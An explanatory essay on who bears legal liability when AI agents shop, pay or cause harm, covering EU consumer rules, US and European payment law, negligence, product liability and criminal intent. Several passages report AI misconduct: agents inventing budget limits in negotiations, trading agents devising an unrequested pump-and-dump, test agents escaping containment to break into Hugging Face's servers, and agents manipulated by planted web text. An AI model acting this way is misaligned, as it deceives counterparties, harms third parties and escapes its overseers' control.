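But this remedy adds another notice and another click, and there is evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The inconvenience of confirming might still do some good, because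 a provider that takes commissions could not offer fully automatic buying for those purchases, while a rival that takes none could.

The proposal is harder to apply when somebody else's website manipulates the agent. Before the proposal appeared, *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, pointed out that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but not the agents acting for them. Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A page that fools only software may not deceive any consumer. It arguably still distorts a consumer's economic behaviour, since she ends up paying for something she did not want, but a court would have to accept that her agent's behaviour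 is hers.

The list of practices banned in all circumstances looks more dependable here. Dolejš counts 62 of them, including ten dark patterns, one of which is creating a false impression of scarcity. A regulator can use a hotel's bookings to check a claim that only two rooms are left, without asking who read the claim.

None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council have still to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list protection in relation to AI agents among the questions they have yet to examine. Other governments are relying on existing law. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission,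 said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. In DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), four British regulators set out how existing rules apply to AI agents.

When an agent buys the wrong thing for a European consumer, the most useful protection may be the older right to withdraw from a purchase, which doesn't depend on anyone reading the terms beforehand. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, so a person can inspect a kettle after the agent has ordered it. The right does not cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a fixed date, so for those the customer relies on the agent's checks before it buys.

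## Who authorised the payment when an agent pays?

A customer who cannot send back what her agent bought will probably call her bank. Banks in the United States and Europe must refund most payments that a customer did not authorise. This rule works well when a thief has used her card, but less well when she gave the card to the agent herself.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a printer for no more than $200, and the agent pays a shop $520. Whether she gets her money back depends on which country's law applies and whether the agent used a debit or credit card.

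### Where a payment expects a person

In an ordinary online purchase, the customer enters her card number at the checkout. The shop's bank sends a request over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer checks the account, estimates the risk of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. Bankers call this approval "authorisation". The term is confusing because an issuer can approve a payment that its customer never wanted.

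Card networks distinguish cardholder-initiated payments, which the customer starts and takes part in, from merchant-initiated payments, such as monthly subscription charges, which the merchant starts under permission the customer gave earlier. Visa (2025) advises merchants to link each later payment to the original one so that the issuer can check that the customer consented. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, an agent's purchase fits neither category. The user is absent when the agent pays, and if the agent picked the shop, the user may never have bought anything there, in which case there is no original payment to link to.

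Fraud checks also look for signs of a human buyer. Many issuers use 3-D Secure, a protocol that can compare up to 150 pieces of data about the device and how someone is using it. An agent running in a data centre looks unusual on many of these measures. The issuer then asks for a one-time code or a fingerprint, which the agent cannot supply, so a legitimate purchase fails. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) adds that banks often treat several payments in quick succession as a sign of a stolen card, though this is normal for an agent.

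Finally, the customer is supposed to read her statement and complain about anything wrong. Her bank can then start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the same chain of companies. According to McKenzie's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, a history of these rules by a former Stripe employee, a bank employee typically takes about three minutes to decide a dispute. In that time the employee can check whether a parcel arrived, but can't reconstruct what a user told her agent three weeks ago unless somebody kept a record.

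### Debit cards

Regulation E, which implements a 1978 US law on electronic transfers, covers debit cards and other payments from consumers' bank accounts. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), the regulation treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. The bank has to investigate promptly and bears the burden of proving that the consumer authorised the transfer. It cannot hold her carelessness against her, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

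When a thief takes a debit card, the consumer's liability depends on how quickly she reports it, as Benton (2025) of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*:

- She can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is gone.
- She can lose up to $500 if she takes longer but reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer.
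- There is no limit for transfers made after those 60 days and before she reports it, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.

In one of Benton's examples, a consumer learns on 1 January that someone has stolen her card. The thief spends $100 and then $600 that week, and another $400 in April, more than 60 days after the statement went out. She reports the theft the day after the April purchase and can lose $900. Her liability would be lower if she had reported the missing card promptly, or read her statement and reported the charges on it, so the limits assume that a person is there to notice.

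They may not help the user with the printer. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The regulation's official commentary applies this rule to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer fully liable. If an agent counts as such a person, the user bears the whole $520, not just the $320 above her limit. If it does not, and the payment was unauthorised, she could lose at most $50.

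Lawyers disagree about how clear this is. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by a trade group for US retail banks, calls the exception's application to agents "unclear, at best". The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* considers it "largely settled" between user and bank that anyone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows.

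Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software cannot be the person to whom the cardholder furnished the card, but she is probably still responsible for the payment. If the agent is only a tool, she initiated the payment herself. If the developer initiated it, she furnished the card to the developer. Goodwin's answer therefore seems right for an ordinary overspend.

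The argument that the exception applies is less convincing when a stranger has manipulated the agent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats a payment as unauthorised if a hacker breaks into a consumer's phone and pays from her mobile wallet, even though she gave the wallet company her card details. Someone who takes control of an agent is in much the same position. But text planted on a web page might only persuade the agent to buy a more expensive printer from a genuine shop. Nobody has stolen the card details in that case, so a bank could reasonably argue that the exception still applies. FBT Gibbons notes that the Bureau has not directly addressed agents that have real access and misuse it.

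Regulation E does not protect companies. The state laws that govern business transfers let a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody at the company authorised it. A company that gives an agent its bank credentials therefore has to rely mostly on its own controls.

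### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for US credit cards, also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But it counts a charge as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder gave the seller reason to believe. She gave the agent a valid card number, and the shop never saw the limit she had set for the agent, so the charge would probably count as authorised. Regulation Z's commentary also makes a cardholder liable when a relative or co-worker she allowed to use the card exceeds the authority she gave them.

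Keeping the printer would weaken her case further, because unauthorised use also requires that the cardholder received no benefit. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a Connecticut cardholder had accepted $25 a month to let someone be a second user of his account. The court held that he could not call the charges unauthorised because he had benefited from the arrangement.

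A credit card gives her another remedy, which does not depend on who had authority. She can dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If she refuses the printer at the door, she can plausibly say she never accepted it. It is harder to claim that the shop did not deliver as agreed, because it sent exactly what the agent ordered at the price the agent accepted.

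If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits her and recovers the money from the shop, so the loss falls on a business that did nothing wrong. Goodwin expects some users who simply regret a purchase to claim a failure of delivery. Large merchants can contractually require the agent's provider to cover such losses, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. Suresh's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* warns merchants about customers who falsely claim that an agent acted outside their instructions, and says issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no record of those instructions. Suresh's employer, the payment processor Worldpay, sells tools for detecting agents and may benefit from this warning, but customers do have an incentive to make false claims.

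### Strong customer authentication

European and British law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must prove her identity with two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she holds (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). The bank must also show her the amount and the payee, and link her approval to both. If either changes, the approval is no longer valid, which stops a criminal from redirecting or increasing the payment after she has approved it.

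Permission given to an agent in advance fits the current rules badly, because a user who allows "up to €200, from whichever shop is cheapest" does not yet know the amount or the payee. Freshfields notes that none of these rules explicitly cover authentication by anything other than a human.

Practitioners nevertheless see several lawful ways for an agent to pay. Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments* suggests that the user could authenticate once, perhaps when she enrols the agent, and the agent could then pay with a token, a substitute credential that records her authentication. She could also add a shop to her bank's list of trusted beneficiaries, after which payments to that shop need no new authentication. That would suit weekly groceries from the same supermarket, but not a search for the cheapest printer. Freshfields also suggests tokens limited in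 time and scope, and wallets that the user preloads with a fixed budget.

A token may not satisfy the required link to a specific amount and payee, because approving a maximum is different from approving a price. Merchant-initiated payments generally avoid this problem, because the payee starts them under an earlier authenticated agreement. But Grabowski and Costea (2026) argue in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* that an agent's payments are not equivalent, because the payee does not start them. They add that a provider whose software starts payments directly from bank accounts may need a payment licence.

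The safest option is to have the person approve the purchase at the end. On 2 July 2026 Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from a company that builds web agents, reports that more than 30 issuers took part and that passkeys met the authentication requirement. A passkey is a credential on the user's device that she unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint. If she sees the shop and the price when she unlocks it, the rule works as intended, but the agent can no longer buy things while she sleeps. Many shoppers may prefer this. In a Worldpay survey that Suresh cites, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and 95% had at least one concern about it.

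Suppose the printer's buyer lives in France and gave the agent a limit of €200, but it paid €520. Under the EU's payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. If the bank failed to require strong authentication, she normally bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. She therefore has a strong claim if she authenticated a token capped at €200 and her bank let €520 through.

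Her claim is weaker if she gave the bank a general permission and mentioned the €200 only to the agent, since the bank can argue that she consented. She might still rely on a rule for card payments started through the payee, which lets a payer reclaim the money within eight weeks if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. The rule suits hotel and car-hire bills, and its application to agents is untested.

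British rules are similar, and Pinsent Masons finds no guidance in them on who is responsible when an agent orders too much. Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's scheme for people tricked by fraudsters into sending money. Under that scheme, the customer's bank usually reimburses her and splits the cost equally with the recipient's bank, up to £85,000. This would make sense for a payment that a fraudster obtained through an agent, but it is a poor model for the printer example because the recipient's bank served an honest shop.

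### The parent's password

The company that designed the purchase process may also be responsible, whatever the bank's position. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases children had made in games. The children could spend real money on virtual goods, sometimes as much as $99.99 at a time, using a card stored in a parent's account.

After a parent entered the password for one purchase at Apple, the child could buy more without it for 15 minutes. The Commission alleged that Apple did not explain this to parents. Google at first required no password for purchases inside apps. It later added a password prompt that did not mention the charge, and entering the password allowed further purchases for 30 minutes. Amazon also began without a password requirement and added one in stages after parents complained.

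Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Amazon went to court, and in April 2016 a federal judge held it liable for charging account holders without their express, informed consent. More than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds. The legal basis was the ban on unfair business practices, which covers practices that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

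The companies had treated a stored card, and at most a recently entered password, as the parent's consent to every purchase in a session. The situation is similar when a user logs in on Monday and her agent is still spending on Friday. The cases suggest that a valid credential is poor evidence of consent to a particular charge, and that the company that designed the purchase process may have to obtain better evidence.

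The comparison has limits. Apple, Google and Amazon ran the stores, designed the prompts and took a share of each sale. A shop that receives an order from an independent agent does none of this on the user's side, so the agent's provider is the closer counterpart to those companies. The parents also hadn't asked their children to buy anything, whereas the user asked her agent to spend up to $200. A provider that promises to respect that limit and fails to enforce it would probably face more legal risk than one whose agent bought a $190 printer the user disliked.

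### What the card networks require

Card networks can set rules for everyone who takes part in a payment, and they have moved faster than legislatures. Visa released a framework for agents on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Goodwin, the rules require a provider of agent payments to register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records.

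TinyFish quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". On its own, this clause would make the user responsible for the $520 charge. But the same rules require the provider to enforce her limit, which would have blocked the charge. Goodwin warns that complying with network rules does not protect a provider from its own customers' claims. Networks can add to the rights that Regulation E grants, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau makes clear that they cannot take those rights away.

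Visa adds a promise that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised charges. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a blog from a company in the disputes business, says Visa has confirmed that the promise covers purchases by agents. This may protect cardholders less than it appears to, because it is difficult to decide whether an agent's overspending counts as unauthorised. TinyFish found no dispute code specific to agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides.

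FBT Gibbons reported in spring 2026 that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents. Mastercard has instead used a programme called Agent Pay. On 30 September it added risk-assessment services to the programme, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026). American Express promised in April to back its cardholders' purchases through registered agents. Suresh points out that this promise does not settle what the merchant loses.

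Technical protocols may prevent some disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches a cryptographic signature, which reveals any later change, to both the user's stated limits and the final shopping basket. If the limit is $200 and the basket totals $520, software can stop the payment. Stripe and OpenAI use a token that works only for one merchant and one basket total. This stops the agent from spending more than that total, but it does not ensure that the user wanted what was in the basket.

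A protocol cannot enforce a limit that nobody stated. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. Any traveller would see that the ticket is unusable, but the payment record would show no problem.

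Agents can also pay outside the card networks. A protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase lets software pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle at once and have no chargebacks. FBT Gibbons concludes that Regulation E's protection does not apply to them, while the Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether the regulation covers cryptocurrency. The association worries that agents will choose such payments to keep fees low, and that users will learn they lack protection only when something goes wrong.

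### The person behind the account

A bank should know whose account a payment came from, whichever route it takes through the banking system. Know-your-customer checks are meant to prevent money laundering and enforce sanctions, and they also help investigators trace money to someone they can question. Before opening an account for an individual, a US bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and then verify the person's identity.

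A company has no date of birth, and another company may own it. US rules therefore generally require banks to identify every human who owns at least 25% of the company and one who has significant control over it. An AI agent is neither a human nor a company, so it cannot be the customer, even when it fills in the whole application, as it does at Meow.

The bank's identity check still works fairly well, but it establishes only whose account it is. The bank can know who is buying the printer without knowing that she set a $200 limit. It may also have checked her identity years before she installed an agent.

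Payment companies are therefore building "know your agent" checks, which identify the software and its provider. Visa (2026) announced an agent registry and a scoring system in June. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are working on a shared protocol with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens tied to one authorised agent and separate identifiers for purchases by agents. These measures could make the exception in Regulation E fairer to consumers. A user can withdraw an agent's permission by telling her bank, but the bank can act on this only if it can distinguish the agent's payments from hers.

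### Who should pay

Banks expect customers to call them first, even when the bank had no part in the mistake. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive it was unclear who must put things right if an agent buys something nobody asked for. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks. These rules would benefit banks, since developers would share costs that may now fall on banks, but they would also give users somewhere to complain.

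Regulators have given few definite answers. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, said in June 2026 that her department was working out how existing consumer protections should apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

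Consumer advocates have not settled on a detailed position either. Those at the Consumer Bankers Association's autumn 2025 symposium supported regulation based on principles rather than on a particular technology. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* warns that agent purchasing is arriving faster than most people expect and that its risks are already measurable, but it discusses the market as a whole rather than who should refund whom.

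The New York attorney's answer makes the most sense for the printer purchase. The provider received the $200 instruction and could have blocked the payment, while the bank and the shop saw only an ordinary order for $520. But a right against the provider may be worth little if the user has to enforce it alone. People at the symposium doubted that many consumers would sue over small sums, partly because most online services require arbitration and rule out class actions. Card payments already give customers an alternative to suing, since a bank can refund its customer first and then recover the money through the chain of contracts. The bank could recover the money from an agent's provider this way only if the provider were part of that chain and the buyer had paid by a method that has one.

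## How do negligence, intent and punishment apply when no person chose the act?

A stranger harmed by another person's agent usually has no contract with anyone involved, whereas a user whose agent overspends can at least complain to companies she has contracts with.

Suppose a building manager tells an agent to keep heating costs down. The agent turns off the heating in an empty top-floor office over a freezing weekend, and a pipe bursts. The water ruins the furniture in the flat below and the ovens of a bakery on the ground floor. The manager never thought about pipes, and the agent's developer has never heard of the building. The tenant and the baker would have to rely on tort law, which compensates people for wrongs that don't depend on a contract, and their most likely claim is negligence.

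### What the baker must prove

A negligence claim has four elements.

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. California's rule is very general. The California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill summarises it as making people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the US judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. A precaution is required if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.
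- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless.
- Harm: the claimant suffered a loss that courts compensate. Injury and property damage count, but purely financial losses often don't. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby.

If a caretaker had turned off the heating, the baker would have a strong case, since any reasonable caretaker knows that pipes freeze. Breach and causation both presume someone like the caretaker, who could have foreseen the flood and acted differently. The caretaker's employer would have to pay too, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this rule does not simply carry over to software, because the employer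 is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent cannot commit one when it has no legal duties to breach.

The baker therefore has to show that someone was careless earlier, either the manager in deciding to use the agent or the developer in designing it. That changes the numbers in Hand's formula. Suppose each freezing weekend under the agent's control has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 flood. The expected loss in one building is $5, so the manager need not pay someone $100 to check the pipes. But if the agent runs 100,000 buildings, its developer should expect ten floods and $500,000 of damage every such weekend. If adding a minimum temperature would cost $200,000, the developer is careless to leave it out. The developer only has to foresee that some buildings will flood, not this particular flood.

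In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence reasoning to a chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The customer had reasonably relied on the answer and lost the discount, so the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The airline pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

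Rivers reached this result without establishing how the chatbot produced its answer, which the airline did not explain to him. The case was easy in one respect, because a company can reasonably be expected to describe its own refund policy correctly. It was also a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. It would be much harder to show that a developer was careless if it could document months of testing.

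### Blaming the software

Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a similar argument. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who authored the law as AB 316, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

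The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, and the statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The building manager can't argue that the agent acted alone, but he can argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to turn off the heating. An agent's surprising behaviour can support either argument, so much will depend on how strictly judges separate them. The statute doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the baker still has to prove all four elements.

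### Is carelessness the right test?

Tort scholars broadly agree that a human or a company should answer for harm an AI agent causes. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should hold the people who design and deploy AI to objective standards, which depend on conduct rather than state of mind. Their main principle is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty. So a company that uses AI to manage a client's money would owe the same very high level of care as a human adviser.

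If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, Ayres and Balkin would compare it to a badly designed product rather than a negligent journalist. The court would then examine how the developer chose the training material, tested the model and filtered its output. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest defence of negligence, as applied to the large general-purpose models behind most current agents. It argues that negligence is flexible enough to cover a single model that may write software, give medical information and negotiate a lease. It adds that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer than a rule that makes the developer pay for all harm. A company under that rule could charge for only part of the good its model does,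 so it might hold back a model that would leave society better off.

Ramakrishnan would still change the law in two ways:

- Developers would owe a duty to avoid financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This would help with the fourth element, which matters because agents that work online are more likely to cost people money than to flood a bakery.
- A jury could hear a case without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could expect. The baker might benefit from this, since a heating system that freezes its own pipes has plainly malfunctioned.

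Other scholars, including Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil, prefer strict liability, under which the claimant need not prove carelessness. US courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which can injure people even when the workers take every reasonable precaution. Weil argues that advanced AI is similar because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe. If a developer followed the best available methods and its system still did serious harm, the victims would bear the loss under negligence law.

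Weil also worries about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a certain kind of failure does $1 million of harm 999 times out of 1,000 and $100 billion once, and the developer is worth $10 billion. On average, about $90 million of harm per failure would go unpaid. A developer that expects to pay $1 million after an ordinary failure has far too little reason to prevent the rare one. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in ordinary cases that could have ended in catastrophe. To set those damages, a court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

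Ramakrishnan's reply includes an objection to tort liability in general. Victims can use a developer's research into its model's dangers as evidence in court, so the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from doing that research and publishing the results, even though society depends heavily on them to discover the dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate and that governments urgently need to regulate developers in advance.

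The two positions are closer in ordinary cases than their names suggest. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, the baker could take her case to a jury almost as easily as under strict liability. The positions differ when a developer convinces the jury that it took every reasonable precaution. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) recommends refining existing law but comes close to strict liability on one point, by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under US product law, a manufacturer is liable for such defects however careful it was.

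### The European rule on defective products

The European Union has chosen liability without fault for much of this field. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI accessed over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

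A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release, so a developer can't escape liability merely because its agent picked up the dangerous behaviour later. Many victims would still find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a complex model, so a court must presume one if the developer withholds relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A developer can usually still avoid liability for a defective product by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

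If the building were in Munich, the directive would help the tenant more than the baker. It lets natural persons claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes. The tenant could claim for her furniture from the agent's developer, but the baker would need to claim for her ovens under national law. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so someone whose agent signed a bad contract could not use it to recover the money. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

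### Intent in the design of a program

Other rules depend on what a person meant to do. Flooding a bakery on purpose is a crime and may lead to punitive damages, while flooding it carelessly usually leads only to compensation. When software acts in milliseconds, no one may have been thinking about the particular act.

Spoofing, a form of market manipulation, is a good test case because US law defines it by intent. A trader commits it by placing an order with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The false order makes other traders believe there is more supply or demand than there is. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, usually because prices have moved, so a cancelled order alone doesn't prove spoofing.

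In 2011 the commodities trader Michael Coscia commissioned software that placed small orders he wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the market. He made about $1.4 million in less than three months. The software timed each order and cancellation, so prosecutors had to prove intent from its design. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy and had asked for features that would keep them from being filled. Trading records supported this testimony. On one exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were at least partly filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

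Coscia didn't need to have thought about any individual order, because his instructions applied to all of them. The case therefore extends easily to anyone who tells an AI agent to deceive the market, but it is much less useful when nobody gave such an instruction. Arbel and colleagues cite research by David Byrd in which AI trading agents developed a pump-and-dump strategy (pushing up a price and then selling) that no human had asked for. A firm that deployed such an agent would have no programmer who could testify about a decoy.

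Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to apply rules about intent to AI programs. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where the law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, a court could ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin explain that the law often requires proof of a person's state of mind in order to protect liberty, but software has no liberty to protect. For instance, a US politician who sues for libel must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Without this rule people might be afraid to speak, but that concern doesn't apply to software, which cannot be afraid.

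This is persuasive for civil claims against companies. In criminal law, however, it would mean that a person could go to prison for carelessness under a statute that Congress wrote for deliberate fraud.

Gervais and Nay also think that courts can attribute intent without finding a mind, as they have done with corporations for more than a century, but they are more cautious about punishment. They look for guilt in the decision to deploy the machine, not in the machine itself. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who releases a powerful agent into a stock market without safeguards might meet that definition even if they never imagined the particular fraud it committed. Deliberately avoiding tests may not protect them, since courts can treat wilful blindness as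 knowledge.

To find out what a deployer should expect, Gervais and Nay ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and corrupted settings. The agent never switched to a different goal in 50 trials, even when it gave up. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

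The negotiation result matters more for recklessness, because a company that knows its agent may lie about its budget can hardly claim to be surprised when the agent misleads a supplier. Persistence in fixing a web service is weaker evidence that an agent would break the law to reach its goal. An AI coding agent ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results with little human direction, so the experiments should be repeated before a prosecutor relies on them.

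### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing experimental models. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. A human employee who did this could be prosecuted under computer-crime law. But that law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

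California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from conduct he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

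The suit is based on unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. California's unfair competition law also covers misleading statements to the public, and Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that lets governments stop conduct that endangers the community. In 2017, a California appeals court held companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. That is probably why the complaint stresses that OpenAI developed its models "knowingly". If Bonta can show that OpenAI knowingly chose the conditions that led to the attack, he doesn't have to prove that anyone intended it.

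OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a weak answer to a nuisance claim, since a common danger can still be a nuisance. It could matter more in a negligence case, where juries often compare a defendant's precautions with those of its competitors. OpenAI also says that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. Other states are investigating too, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August.

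Strict product liability would probably not have applied to this incident. OpenAI was running the agents itself and had not sold them, and Ramakrishnan lists such internal use among the gaps in product liability. The EU's directive has the same gap, since it covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can.

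### Which agent, and whose?

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The attack should have been unusually easy to trace, since all the agents belonged to one developer with access to its own records.

Tracing an act is harder when agents from several companies work together. Arbel and colleagues point out that a court can't consider negligence until it knows which AI acted and for whom. In their example of the home internet connection, the records show an agent that no company or user claims. Copies of the same model may be working for different people, so identifying the model does not identify the principal. People who use agents have little reason to make tracing easier, because a clear record could make them liable.

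This weakens deterrence even if the penalties are severe. A fine deters a self-interested person if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain. If someone can make $10,000 from a fraud and investigators trace one fraud in 20, the fine must exceed $200,000. A person with only $50,000 cannot pay that, and raising the fine above what they have adds no deterrence. Prison is the traditional way to deter people who cannot pay, but it requires a human whom a court can convict.

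Identifying the principal may still not be enough. Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system that, when a Walmart employee commits murder, could punish Walmart but not the employee. Punishing Walmart would be useful if a manager had encouraged the crime or ignored a warning. But often only the employee knew of the plan and could easily have stopped it. Similarly, a careful user may be unable to predict what an agent will do, and watching its every step would defeat the purpose of having one.

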